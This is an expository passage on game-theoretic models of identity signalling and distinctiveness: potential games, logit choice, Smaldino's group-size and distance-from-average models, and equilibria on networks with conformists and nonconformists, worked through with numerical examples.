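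The game therefore explains how much variety a population will have, but not which style will be at the centre. The central style depends on the starting point and the order of moves, and it can change later if people make mistakes. Suppose Dan, at 0 in the pattern (0, 1, 1, 2), jumps by mistake to 3, which lowers his payoff by 0.5625 and raises the average to 1.75. If Dan gets the next turn, he will go back. But if Ann gets it, she can gain 0.5625 by moving from 1 to 2, and the choices become (1, 2, 2, 3). The whole pattern has then moved up one step, although only two people changed their choices, and nobody has a reason to undo it.

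With repeated mistakes, the crowd wanders up and down the scale while roughly keeping its shape. A larger population wanders more slowly, because each mistake moves the average less. Mistakes therefore give a well-mixed population another way to keep changing, besides simultaneous moves. This wandering is a poor model of a trend, though, because away from the ends of the scale each step is as likely to reverse the last one as to continue it.

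The arbitrariness disappears if people have their own preferences about where to be. Blanchet and Carlier (2012), in *Optimal transport and Cournot-Nash equilibria*, describe people choosing holiday destinations. They dislike crowding but want to be near other holidaymakers, and they pay to travel from home. Blanchet and Carlier proved that, under suitable assumptions about the costs, there is exactly one equilibrium when the destinations lie along a line. Travel costs give each person a reason to stay near home, so shifting everyone along the line by the same distance would no longer suit them all equally well. In identity signalling, home might correspond to the style a person would choose if nobody were watching.

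### What happens when people make mistakes

To work out how often a population will be in each state, we need a rule for how people make mistakes. The usual rule is logit choice, which *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) traces to Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993). At each step, one randomly picked person chooses each available identity with a probability proportional to exp(β × its payoff). The number β (beta) measures how closely people follow their payoffs. At β = 0, they choose every identity with equal probability. When β is positive, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, and when β is large, people almost always choose a best reply.

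In a game with an exact potential, the long-run probability of any complete set of choices X is

exp(βΦ(X))/Z

where Z is the sum of exp(βΦ) over all possible sets of choices, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take two sets of choices, X and Y, that differ only in what Ann does. When Ann gets a turn, the odds of her choosing her part of Y rather than her part of X are exp(β × her gain), and her gain equals the difference in Φ. If Y is already more common than X by exactly that factor, moves from X to Y happen as often as moves from Y to X. The same balance holds for every such pair, so the probabilities stay as they are.

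With four people and four identities, there are only 256 sets of choices, so we can calculate the long-run probabilities exactly. For λ = 1.5, they are as follows.

| β | Share of time spent in one of the 24 equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 99% |

All 24 equilibria have the same Φ, so the population splits its time in these equilibria equally between those centred on 1 and those centred on 2. Logit choice therefore selects the pattern but not its position. Equilibria can also have different shapes, as Golman and colleagues note of their 100-person example. Small mistakes then favour the shape with the highest Φ.

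When mistakes are common, how often a pattern occurs also depends on the number of ways to produce it. The pattern with two people at 1 and two at 2 has Φ = −3.75, as does the pattern with one person at each of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Four named people can form the two pairs in 6 ways and spread out in 24, so the spread-out pattern is four times as common at every β. An observer who saw only how often each pattern occurred might mistake some of this difference for a stronger wish to be distinct.

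A tiny shared preference can determine where a large crowd ends up on the scale. Suppose that each step up is worth an extra 0.05 to everyone in a population of 100, which is small compared with their payoffs of about −22. Moving the whole crowd up one step adds 100 × 0.05 = 5 to Φ. With β = 1, each copy of a pattern is then e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the copy one step below it. In the long run, the crowd is near the top of the scale nearly all the time.

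A population can take a very long time to approach its long-run probabilities, however. Auletta and colleagues show that this time grows exponentially with β in some games, including two-person coordination games, and stays bounded in others. In the four-person example, Dan jumps from 0 to 3 on about one in four of his turns when β = 1, but on only about one in 280 when β = 10. People who rarely make mistakes will stay near wherever they first settled for a long time, so the starting point may be a better guide to their behaviour than the formula.

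The choices with the highest Φ aren't always the ones people like best. Suppose Al and Bea each get 3 if both wear red scarves and 4 if both wear blue. If they differ, the one in red gets 2 and the one in blue gets 0. Both would rather match in blue, but a person who switches alone loses 3 if both were wearing red and only 2 if both were wearing blue. Φ is therefore higher by 1 when both wear red. With β = 3, they spend about 20 times as long both in red as both in blue.

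### Whether people bunch too much

In the identity game, Φ differs from people's total payoff mainly because total payoff counts the crowding between each matching pair twice, while Φ counts it once. The spread around the average affects both almost identically when N is large, so maximizing total payoff is almost the same as maximizing Φ with λ doubled. Because the crowd's width is proportional to the cube root of λ, the crowd that maximizes total payoff is wider than the equilibrium crowd by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26.

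| Distance from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People at equilibrium** | 15.5 | 14.9 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **People for highest total payoff** | 12.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

These figures are again for N = 100 and λ = 1.5, and each count beyond the centre applies to both sides. People bunch too much because anyone who joins a popular identity makes it a little less distinctive for everyone already there, but doesn't suffer that loss themselves.

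The average payoff is about −21.8 at equilibrium and −20.7 in the best arrangement, a loss of only about 5%. Payoffs in the best arrangement are also unequal. Someone at the centre gets about −17, while someone five steps out gets −29.5 and could raise that to about −18.5 by moving to the centre. Keeping people away from the centre would require compensating them or charging for crowding. A fee of λ for every match would be enough, since each person would then act as if λ had doubled. Blanchet and Carlier propose taxes for the same purpose in their model, where the loss can be much larger. In one numerical example, the total cost at equilibrium is about 1.8 times the lowest possible.

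The conclusion that people bunch too much also depends on how we measure conformity. In the payoff used so far, people care about their distance from the average, but they might instead care about their average squared distance from each of the others. As the previous section explained, the two measures lead to the same choices, apart from the slight effect of a person's own choice on the average.

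The two measures lead to different total payoffs. Under the second measure, someone who moves to the edge to escape a crowd also moves further from most of the others, which lowers the others' payoffs. The distance between two people affects both their payoffs equally, as a match does, so total payoff is exactly twice the potential. The equilibrium with the highest Φ therefore has the highest total payoff, and there is no excess bunching to correct. Sandholm finds the same kind of proportionality in games where everyone who meets receives the same payoff. Blanchet and Carlier also measure attraction between pairs, but their holidaymakers pay travel costs as well. Their potential includes the travel costs in full but only half of the attraction term, so the equilibrium is still inefficient.

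Both measures fit the same behaviour, so an analyst who sees only what people choose can't tell whether a population is too bunched. To tell the measures apart, the analyst would have to know how someone at the exact centre of a widely scattered population feels. Under the first measure that person fits in perfectly, but under the second they are far from nearly everyone.

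## Two other measures of distinctiveness: group size and distance from the average

So far, the distinctiveness payoff has depended on how many people express exactly the same identity. A person might instead care about how large their group is, as Brewer's theory suggests, or how far they are from the average. Paul Smaldino has helped build a model of each kind, and in both, people who pursue distinctiveness can end up with less of it than they wanted.

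### Wanting a group of the right size

*Theory development with agent-based models* (Smaldino, Calanchini and Pickett, 2015) describes a model that Smaldino and others published in 2012 to test Brewer's theory. Each of N people belongs to one of several groups and wants that group to make up a certain share of the population, d*, which is the same for everyone. If d* is 0.2, people are most satisfied when 20% of the people they observe, counting themselves, belong to their group. The groups differ only in their labels, so no two are more alike than any other two. The number d* reflects both the wish to fit in and the wish to stand out, because a group below that share offers too little company and a group above it offers too little distinctiveness.

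People take turns in random order. On each turn, a person looks at every group's share and moves to the group whose share is closest to d*. People stay where they are if their own group ties for closest, and nobody can found a new group.

If everyone wants a share of 20%, people can still end up in fewer than the five groups that would give them that share. In one run, 50 people began in four groups of eight and two groups of nine, and ended up in three groups of about 17, although the ideal size was 10. Nine is closer to 10 than eight is, so people leave the groups of eight for the groups of nine, and the small groups get smaller. The larger groups soon pass 10, but people keep joining them as long as they are closer to 10 than the small groups are. For example, people leave a group of five for a group of 14, because 14 is four above the ideal and five is five below it.

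Simulations with 3,000 people, starting in 30 groups, ended with a number of groups that matched this formula exactly:

k* = floor[1/(2d*)] + 1

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number, so k* is the smallest number of equal groups that each hold less than 2d*. With d* = 0.2, each group must hold less than 40%, so k* = 3, since two groups would hold 50% each and three would hold 33%.

The limit is 2d* because a nearly empty group falls short of the ideal share by d*, and a group with a share of 2d* exceeds it by the same amount. If the large groups' shares are below 2d*, people prefer those groups to the nearly empty one, so it disappears. If their shares are above 2d*, people prefer the nearly empty group, and it grows back.

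| Ideal share | Number of groups that would give everyone the ideal | Number of groups at the end | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 11 | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 16.7% |
| 20% | 5 | 3 | 33.3% |
| 25% | 4 | 3 | 33.3% |

The smaller the group people want, the closer their actual group is to twice that size. If they want a group of more than 50% of the population, they all end up in a single group.

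Animal groups have a similar problem. *Group Size Optimality and Stability* (2018), in the *Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science*, credits Sibly with pointing out in 1983 that the best group size may not be stable. A lone animal does better by joining a group of that size than by staying alone, even though this makes the group worse for its members. Groups therefore tend to grow beyond the best size. In the 50-person example, someone alone is nine people short of the ideal, so they gain by joining a group until it has 18 members.

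### Why three groups are a coordination failure

Three groups are one of several stable outcomes for 50 people whose ideal group size is 10. Two groups of 13 and two of 12 would also be stable, because all four are above the ideal size and nobody gains by moving between them. Group size would then differ from each person's ideal by about 2.5 members on average, compared with 6.7 in three groups. In five groups of 10, everyone would have their ideal size and nobody would leave. Ending in three groups is a coordination failure, because everyone would prefer four or five but nobody can bring that about alone.

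The better outcomes are also easier to upset. When one group shrinks and the others divide its former members equally, whether it recovers under the published rule depends on the number of groups and how many members it keeps. With three groups, the shrinking one always recovers, even from a single member. With four, it recovers only if it keeps more than five members. With five, it disappears as soon as it drops below 10. A population that starts in six groups passes through a stage with four, but by then the smallest may have too few members to survive.

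Each person's payoff depends only on the size of their own group, so this is a congestion game, although here people prefer a larger group until it reaches the ideal size. Rosenthal's construction therefore gives its potential, Φ. If each person's payoff is minus the number of people by which their group misses the ideal size of ten, the first person to join a group gets −9, the second gets −8, and so on. Φ is the sum of these payoffs over all the groups.

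| Group sizes | Average distance from the ideal size | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | −225 |
| 13, 13, 12, 12 | 2.5 | −198 |
| 17, 17, 16 | 6.7 | −212 |

All three arrangements are pure Nash equilibria. Everyone would be happier with five groups than with four, and happier with four than with three. But Φ is highest with four, because it includes, for each group, the 45 points of dissatisfaction that early members would feel while the group was growing. If people followed the logit rule from the previous section and rarely made mistakes, they would spend most of their time in four groups in the long run.

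Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, proves a more general version of this result. In a hedonic game, a person's payoff depends only on who else is in their group. If everyone shares the same ranking of group sizes, whatever that ranking is, people can always be divided into groups that nobody wants to leave. For example, a teacher might give different amounts of work to project groups of different sizes, so that students prefer pairs to working alone but like groups of three least.

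The guarantee fails if people want groups of different sizes. If there are two groups, and Ann wants one to herself while Ben wants company, Ben keeps joining Ann's group and Ann keeps leaving it, as in the exact-match game when they had different values of λ.

### A rule that ignores the person moving

Under the published switching rule, people judge a group by its size before they join it, so a switch is not always a better reply. Suppose the groups have 17, 17 and 16 members. Someone in a group of 17 sees that 16 is closer to the preferred size of 10 and moves. Their new group now has 17 members and their old one has 16, so they have gained nothing, and someone else can make the same switch.

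If followed exactly, the rule would therefore keep 50 people switching for ever. Smaldino and colleagues report that well-mixed populations always reached a stable equilibrium. The number of groups and their approximate sizes can be stable, but individual choices cannot be unless the groups can be exactly equal. When the ideal size is a whole number, these moves never lower the mover's payoff, so Φ never falls, but it can stay level while people keep moving. People would stop moving if they counted themselves as part of the new group before deciding whether to join it.

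Five groups of 10 would also be slightly more stable if people counted themselves in the size of a group they might join. Suppose one person moves by mistake, leaving groups of nine and 11. Under the published rule, the people in the group of nine prefer the groups that still have 10, so they leave and their group disappears. If they counted themselves, joining a group of 10 would make it 11, which is no better than nine. Someone in the group of 11 would gain by moving to the group of nine. But if a group of 10 lost two members to two different groups, its remaining members would gain by leaving, and it would still collapse.

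### Observing only the neighbours

In another version of the 2012 model, Smaldino and colleagues let people observe only those near them. People occupy a 50 by 50 grid whose opposite edges are joined, so nobody lives at the edge. Each person observes a square centred on themselves, which at its smallest holds nine people, including the observer. Everyone starts at random in one of nine groups and follows the same rule as before, but can join only groups within view.

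The table compares five runs on the grid with the number of groups that the formula predicts for a well-mixed population.

| Ideal share | People in view | Groups if well mixed | What happened on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 9 | 2 | All nine groups survived, and close to half the population switched at every step. |
| 0.33 | 9 | 2 | Five groups survived, in zones of alternating stripes, and almost everyone stopped switching. |
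| 0.26 | 49 | 2 | Stripes formed and four groups lasted a long time before one died out. About 14% kept switching at each step. |
| 0.45 | 49 | 2 | Seven groups survived in separate regions and all switching stopped. |
| 0.19 | 441 | 3 | Four groups formed a regular pattern of staggered clusters. |

Stripes formed in the second run because they give each person almost exactly the ideal group share. In a stripe one person wide, each person shares a group with the two neighbours in their own stripe and with none of the other six. Counting the person themselves, the group makes up three of the nine people, or 0.333. The average share in that run was 0.3319.

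When the ideal share is 0.26, the nearest possible share is two out of nine, so each person wants to match exactly one neighbour. But a pair attracts anyone nearby who isn't in one, and a newcomer turns it into a group of three. People keep switching partly because, again, they don't count themselves, so someone who leaves a group of three to join a pair ends up in another group of three.

People on the grid came much closer to their ideal than people in a well-mixed population. The modellers ran 30 simulations for each combination of ideal share and neighbourhood size, and measured the results after 5,000 steps. When the ideal share was below 0.3, the average share was very close to that ideal. When the ideal was between 0.3 and 0.5 and at least 25 people were in view, the average share was about 0.42 whatever the ideal, probably because only two groups tended to survive. When people wanted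 to be in a majority, many groups lasted on the grid, each a majority in its own area.

A limited view helps because a group that is rare overall can still be the right size locally. In a well-mixed population, all members of a group that is too small have the same reason to leave it. Smaldino and colleagues found that neighbourhoods of intermediate size satisfy people best. In very small ones, people can get stuck in a uniform group or alone in one. In very large ones, groups grow too big, as they do when everyone observes everyone.

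These figures are averages, so they can be close to the ideal even if some people are unsatisfied. If half the people had a share of 0.1 and half had 0.5, the average would be 0.3, although nobody would have that share. People may also not have settled, as in the run with nine groups, where they switched constantly.

The modellers also tested whether the patterns would survive mistakes. For 4,500 steps, each person had a 1% chance of choosing a random group on each turn, and for another 500 steps nobody made mistakes. The results for ideals below 0.5 mostly held up, including the stripes and staggered clusters, but the seven separate regions in the run with an ideal of 0.45 did not. When people wanted to be in a majority, mistakes often led the whole population into one group. People at the border of a local majority are only just in it, so a few mistakes can start a chain of switches.

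In some settings, people can't change groups but can choose whom to spend time with. *Simulating relational event history data* (2025) models such a setting, where everyone wants the same share of their contacts to be with the other group. In simulations with 50 people, the average share could reach the ideal as long as the minority was larger than 10% of the population. With a minority of 10%, people fell short, especially when they wanted many contacts outside their group.

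The difficulty arises because each contact between the groups involves one person from each, so both groups have the same number of these contacts. For these contacts to make up the same share of everyone's total, the two groups must also have the same number of contacts overall. With five people in the minority and 45 in the majority, each minority member would need nine times as many contacts as each majority member.

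### Wanting to be a certain distance from the average

In the second model, by Smaldino and Epstein, expressed identities are positions on a line, and distinctiveness is distance from the average. The distance is measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation, σ (sigma), is the square root of the average squared distance from the average, so it describes how spread out the population is. Person i's ideal position is

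x_i* = x̄ + δ_iσ

where x̄ is the population average and δ_i (delta) is a fixed number for each person. Someone with δ = 2 wants to be two standard deviations above the average, and someone with δ = −2 wants to be two below it. The idea is that standing out takes more effort in a varied crowd. A dark grey suit is noticeable in an office where everyone wears black, but not in Times Square.

At each step, everyone moves a fraction k of the way towards their ideal position:

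x_i(t + 1) = x_i(t) + k[x_i*(t) − x_i(t)]

This is a rule for adjusting positions rather than a game with payoffs. It resembles a game in which people's payoffs fall as they get further from their ideal, and in which they ignore the small effect of their own move on the average and the spread.

Suppose Al is at 0 and Bea is at 4, both have δ = 2, and k is one half.

| Step | Al | Bea | Average | σ | Ideal position for both |
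|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 6 |

Both want to be well above average, and they converge on the same point. This happens in any population where everyone has the same δ. They all have the same ideal position, and each covers the same fraction of the distance to it, so every gap between two people shrinks by that fraction:

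σ(t + 1) = (1 − k)σ(t)

δ determines where people end up, but not how fast the spread shrinks. At each step, the average rises by kδσ, and the distance people want to keep above it, δσ, falls by the same amount. Their ideal position therefore stays fixed, and everyone converges on the initial value of x̄ + δσ. Smaldino and Epstein give this as a good approximation when k is small and the average starts near zero, but it is exact whenever everyone moves at the same time.

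Smaldino and Epstein conclude that a quest for distinctiveness can produce conformity. The model supports this, but the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Since δ has a sign, people with the same positive δ all want to be above average, which is impossible in any population. They also get no closer to their goal when distance is measured in standard deviations. If Al starts one standard deviation below the average and Bea one above, they are still there after every step, because the spread shrinks as fast as their distances from the average do. They appear to make progress only because their ideal gets closer in ordinary units. If they ever reached the same point, σ would be zero, and the position two standard deviations above the average would be the average itself.

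### When people want different distances

Most populations would contain people with different values of δ. Let δ̄ be the average preference and s the standard deviation of the preferences. At each step, a person's distance from the average shrinks by the factor 1 − k, and the wish to be distinct adds k(δ_i − δ̄)σ. The starting distances fade while the additions keep arriving in the same proportions, so people gradually sort themselves in order of δ. After that, the additions have a spread of ksσ, and

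σ(t + 1) = (1 − k)σ(t) + ksσ(t) = [1 + k(s − 1)]σ(t)

The spread therefore shrinks if s is below 1 and grows without limit if s is above 1. Before people have sorted themselves, the spread is at most what this formula gives, so s below 1 guarantees a collapse from any starting point. Even when s is above 1, people can collapse together without ever changing places, but only if k is small and their starting positions exactly mirror their preferences, as when two people each start on the side the other wants.

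Smaldino and Epstein found the same threshold by simulation. They drew the preferences of 500 people from a normal distribution with an average of zero, and with k = 0.01 the outcome changed from convergence to divergence at about s = 1. Very close to 1, some runs converged and others diverged, as expected, because the spread of 500 randomly drawn preferences rarely matches that of the distribution exactly. They also proved the result for two people with opposite preferences. The main text places the condition on the spread of the two people's positions, but the proof in the appendix concerns the spread of their preferences.

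The spread shrinks slowly near the threshold. With k = 0.01, it takes about 690 steps to halve when s is 0.9, and about 6,900 steps when s is 0.99. An observer could easily mistake such a population for a stable one. Meanwhile, the average moves by kδ̄σ at each step, so even a slight imbalance in preferences can eventually move the whole population far. The total distance moved after sorting is δ̄σ/(1 − s), where σ is the spread when sorting ends. This explains why the simulated populations closest to the threshold tended to converge furthest from where they began.

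The general rule also covers a population with two types. In this model, a conformist has δ = 0 and wants to be exactly average, while a nonconformist wants to be δ_N standard deviations above average. If nonconformists are a share p of the population, the standard deviation of the preferences is δ_N√(p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to 1 gives the critical value

δ_N* = 1/√(p(1 − p))

Below this value, the two types converge, and above it they keep moving apart forever, provided the nonconformists start on the side they want to be on. The critical value is 2 when half the population is nonconformist, 3.3 when a tenth is, and about 10 when one person in a hundred is. A small minority can therefore want to be much more extreme before it splits the population. When the population splits, the conformists follow the average, which the nonconformists keep pulling upwards, so both types move in the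 same direction at different speeds.

Smaldino and Epstein stress how much influence a small minority can have. In one set of simulations, the nonconformists wanted to be about 3 standard deviations above average, while the rest wanted on average to be 0.2 below. A minority of 8% could pull the majority a long way upwards, and populations with a larger minority rarely converged. The formulas above give similar figures. The average preference turns positive when the minority passes about 6%, and s reaches 1 when it is about 10%. The minority has this much influence in the model because each nonconformist's preference is 15 times as strong as the typical majority member's, so one nonconformist balances 15 of the others.

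### Keeping a fixed distance

Neither convergence nor endless divergence looks much like a society with a lasting range of styles or opinions. Smaldino and Epstein therefore add a small positive constant, ε (epsilon), to the spread:

x_i* = x̄ + δ_i(σ + ε)

With the constant ε, a person wants to be δ_iε away from the others even when everyone is in the same place and σ is zero. The constant matters a lot in a uniform crowd, but little once the crowd is varied.

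Once people have sorted themselves, the spread changes until the pull towards the average balances the wish to be distinct. Setting σ = (1 − k)σ + ks(σ + ε) and solving gives

σ = sε/(1 − s)

With ε = 0.1, the population settles at a spread of 0.1 if s is 0.5 and at 0.9 if s is 0.9. The constant prevents a collapse when preferences differ, but the spread still grows without limit if s is 1 or more.

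People can keep moving even when the spread is steady. The average moves by kδ̄(σ + ε) at each step, so it stops only if the preferences average out to zero. Otherwise the whole population moves along the line with the distances between people unchanged, which Smaldino and Epstein call a travelling wave.

Suppose a tenth of the population are nonconformists who want to be 3 standard deviations above average, and the rest are conformists. With ε = 0.1, s is 0.9 and the spread settles at 0.9. The nonconformists are then 3 units above the conformists, and the average is 0.3 above the conformists. The conformists want to close that gap of 0.3. The nonconformists are 2.7 above the average and want to be 3 above it, so they are also 0.3 short. With k = 0.01, both groups move up by 0.003 at each step, so neither gap ever closes.

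If everyone has the same δ, the spread still shrinks to zero, but the population never stops moving. At any moment it looks completely conformist, even though the wish to be distinct keeps it moving. This resembles fashion more than the random wandering in the previous section does, because each step continues in the same direction. But the sign of δ alone sets that direction, so the model doesn't explain why a fashion would ever reverse.

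The two clusters in the example also form a polarised equilibrium in a well-mixed population. The exact-match game had no such equilibrium, but here a nonconformist doesn't mind sharing a position with every other nonconformist, so crowding doesn't push anyone into the gap between the clusters.

### What people would have to notice

Suppose again that 50 people are at 0 and 50 are at 10. In the exact-match game, someone at 0 would gain a lot by moving to 1. If the same person cared only about group size and wanted to share a label with half the population, they would be perfectly satisfied at 0. They would also be satisfied there if they wanted to be one standard deviation below average, because the average and the standard deviation are both 5.

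Each measure requires people to know something different. In the exact-match game, they need to know the average and how many people express each identity they might choose. In the group-size model, they need to know the share of people in each group they could join. Smaldino and Epstein assume that people correctly sense the average and the standard deviation, but people don't need to be able to name their own δ or know about any particular person or group.

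People may not know how large groups are. In a 2025 survey experiment, YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the share of the public that belonged to groups such as gun owners, pet owners and transgender people. They greatly overestimated small groups. The size of a national group is harder to judge than the size of a group one sees every day, but a similar error would change the outcome of the group-size model. If a group of 10% looked like 20%, someone whose ideal group size is 20% would be content in it, and small groups that die out in the model might survive.

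People may be better at judging averages and spread, although most of the evidence comes from simple visual displays. *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size* (2025) cites experiments in which people could perceive both at once, including when judging the emotions in a set of faces. People can also overestimate the spread, as the paper's title suggests. In Smaldino and Epstein's first model, this would have the same effect as a larger δ. If everyone saw the spread as 25% larger than it was, the population would start to diverge when s passed 0.8 instead of 1.

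People probably judge all these quantities from a few examples that come to mind. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites evidence for this, along with mixed findings on how accurate such estimates are. A few examples can give a fair idea of an average, but not of the size of a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, about two in three random samples of eight people will contain none of its members. Under some conditions, people also tend to imagine a distribution with a single peak, so they might not notice that the population has split into two camps.

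The simulated people in that model use a simpler measure, their rank among the attitudes their neighbours express. Someone can know that they are more radical than most of their friends without knowing by how much. But ranks stay the same when all attitudes move closer together in proportion, so a person who went by rank alone could feel as distinct as ever even when everyone's attitudes had become almost identical.

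## Putting the game on a network: when a potential survives

If people judge how well they fit in from the few others they can see, the payoff should depend on those people and not on the whole population. Golman and colleagues give each person on a network this payoff:

u_i = −‖x_i − x̄_η(i)‖² − λñ_i

Here η(i) is the set of people i observes, x̄_η(i) is their average identity, ñ_i is the number of them who express the same identity as i, and d_i is i's degree.

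The neighbours' average leaves out i's own choice, whereas the population average in the well-mixed game included it. So if everyone observes everyone, the two payoffs describe the same game only after λ is adjusted. A λ of 1.5 in the well-mixed payoff corresponds to about 2.7 in the network payoff with four people and about 1.53 with 100, so the difference again matters mostly in small examples.

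### Mutual links and equal degrees

Suppose first that every link joins two people who observe each other. As in the well-mixed game, a person's average squared distance from their neighbours equals their squared distance from the neighbours' average plus the neighbours' spread, which the person can't change. So when person i moves, the sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖² over i's neighbours changes by d_i times the change in i's conformity penalty.

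Let L be the sum of squared distances across all the links in the network, and let M be the number of links whose two ends match. A move by i affects only i's own links, so

change in −L = d_i × change in i's conformity payoff

change in −λM = change in i's distinctiveness payoff

If everyone has the same degree d, dividing L by d removes the factor in the first line, and the two parts add up to an exact potential:

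Φ = −L/d − λM

This covers the well-mixed population, and also grids on which everyone observes the same number of people.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo all observe one another, with λ = 1.5. If all three are at 0, there are three matching links and Φ = −4.5. When Cleo moves to 1, her payoff rises by 2, from −3 to −1. Now L is 2 and M is 1, so Φ = −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, and Φ has also risen by 2. Nobody can gain by switching alone from (0, 0, 1), so the switching stops there.

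### Unequal degrees with one motive

In most networks some people have more neighbours than others. If people care only about conformity, −L is still a weighted potential, with each person's degree as the weight. Suppose Dan is linked to Ann, Ben and Cleo, who have no other links, and all four are at 0. If Dan moves to 1, his payoff falls by 1 and −L falls by 3, so his weight is 3. If Ann moves instead, her payoff and −L both fall by 1, so her weight is 1.

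If people care only about distinctiveness, −λM is an exact potential whatever their degrees. In *Anti-Coordination Games and Stable Graph Colorings*, Kun, Powers and Reyzin (2013) study a game in which people choose among several colours and want to differ from as many neighbours as possible. They use an equivalent potential, the number of links whose ends have different colours. Every better reply raises it by at least one, so the total number of switches cannot exceed the number of links.

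The opposite game, in which people want to match as many neighbours as possible, also has an exact potential when links are mutual, as Apt, Simon and Wojtczak (2019) point out in *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs*. The potential needs no weights because a person with more neighbours has more matches to gain or lose. Distance from an average doesn't grow with the number of neighbours, which causes problems when people have both motives.

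### A star with no equilibrium

When people have both motives, the conformity part of the potential requires weighting each person's gains by degree, while the distinctiveness part requires linked people to have equal weights. No weights can do both unless linked people have equal degrees. In the four-step test, two linked people, i and j, take turns moving between 0 and 1, and the size of the failure is the sum of their gains around the closed path, which is 2(1/d_j − 1/d_i) for any λ.

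The failure can leave the game without an equilibrium. An example is the star in which Dan is linked to Ann, Ben and Cleo, with λ = 0.5. The table shows each person's payoff from matching and from standing one step away.

| | Matching | One step away |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann, Ben or Cleo, relative to Dan** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Dan, relative to the other three when they all agree** | −1.5 | −1 |

Ann, Ben and Cleo each want to match Dan wherever he is, so all three would match him in any equilibrium. But Dan's loss would then be 1.5, and he could reduce it to 1 by moving one step away. The star therefore has no pure Nash equilibrium, so it cannot have a potential function of any kind.

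If the four start at 0 and can choose only 0 or 1, Dan moves to 1 and the others begin to follow. He stays at 1 when the first follower arrives. When the second arrives, he goes back to 0, where he now has only one match, and the others start to follow him again.

Dan has the same λ as his friends and wants to fit in just as much as they do. He behaves differently only because he has three people to match, while each of them has one. This makes him look like a trendsetter trying to get away from his imitators.

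A stronger wish to stand out can bring the equilibrium back.

| λ | Equilibrium on the star |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | All four express the same identity |
| Between 1/3 and 1 | None |
| Above 1 | For example, Dan at 0 and the other three at 1 |

With more friends around Dan, the gap gets wider. If he has 100, there is no equilibrium for any λ between 0.01 and 1.

### Why sociable people behave like nonconformists

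When there are only two identities, 0 and 1, degree has a simple effect. Suppose a person has d neighbours, and m of them share the person's current identity. The person's payoff is −((d − m)/d)² − λm. Switching would change it to −(m/d)² − λ(d − m). Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of staying:

(2m − d)(1/d − λ)

The first bracket is positive when most neighbours match the person, and the second is positive when d is below 1/λ. People with fewer than 1/λ neighbours therefore want to be in the local majority and act as conformists, while people with more want to be in the local minority and act as nonconformists. Anyone with exactly 1/λ neighbours is indifferent. In the star, 1/λ is 2, so Dan acts as a nonconformist and his friends act as conformists.

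The game has a weighted potential if everyone's number of links, d, is on the same side of 1/λ. When a person with m matching links switches, the total number of matching links, M, changes by d − 2m, which is the switcher's gain divided by (1/d − λ). So M is a weighted potential when everyone acts as a conformist, and −M is one when everyone acts as a nonconformist. Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2019) describe the same divide for people who all observe one another in *On games with coordinating and anti-coordinating agents*. Their game is a potential game if everyone is of the same type, but not if the two types are mixed.

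When a conformist and a nonconformist are linked, one of them always wants to change, as with Al and Bea when only one wanted to match. *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions* (2012) identifies this link as a game of matching pennies. But other neighbours can outweigh this link, so a network containing both types may still have an equilibrium.

*Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) gives several conditions that guarantee an equilibrium when people's types are fixed. One of them carries over easily to this game. An equilibrium exists if everyone with fewer than 1/λ neighbours has at least half of their links to others below that threshold. All these people can then choose 0, and none of them will want to switch. Everyone else acts as a nonconformist and treats the zeros as fixed. They therefore have a potential function among themselves, so their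 choices will settle.

The star is at the opposite extreme, because every link joins a conformist to a nonconformist. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) shows by counting links that such a network can have an equilibrium only if everybody has an even number of neighbours. In equilibrium, each conformist matches at least half of their neighbours, so at least half of all links must match. Each nonconformist matches at most half, so at most half of all links can match. Exactly half of the links therefore match, which requires each person to match exactly half of their neighbours. The star has no equilibrium because everyone except the person at the centre has only one neighbour.

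If Dan had four friends instead of three, and all four were also friends with a second popular person, Eve, the game would have an equilibrium. With λ = 0.3, Dan and Eve would still act as nonconformists and their friends as conformists. Dan could choose 0 and Eve 1, with two friends matching each. This equilibrium is fragile because, with only two identities to choose from, nobody would lose anything by switching.

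Players on a mixed network may also fail to reach an equilibrium that exists. *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with nine conformists and one nonconformist. The game has at least two equilibria, but from some starting arrangements no sequence of best replies leads to any equilibrium.

The two labels fit less well on a longer scale, because Dan wants to be one step away from his friends, not as different from them as possible. If enough identities are available, a person with many neighbours can often avoid matches without going far.

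### Counting matches or measuring their share

The conflict disappears if people respond to the share of their neighbours who match them instead of the number. The distinctiveness payoff becomes −λñ_i/d_i, and both parts of the payoff now need the same weight:

d_i × change in u_i = change in (−L − λM)

So Φ = −L − λM is a weighted potential, with degrees as weights, on every network of mutual links. A pure equilibrium always exists, and people who keep making better replies always reach one. In the star with λ = 0.5, all three of Dan's neighbours match him, which lowers his payoff by 0.5, the same amount Ann loses from her one match. He has no reason to move, and all four can stay at 0.

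With two identities, the advantage of staying becomes (2m − d)(1 − λ)/d. Everyone is now a conformist if λ is below 1 and a nonconformist if it is above 1, however many neighbours they have.

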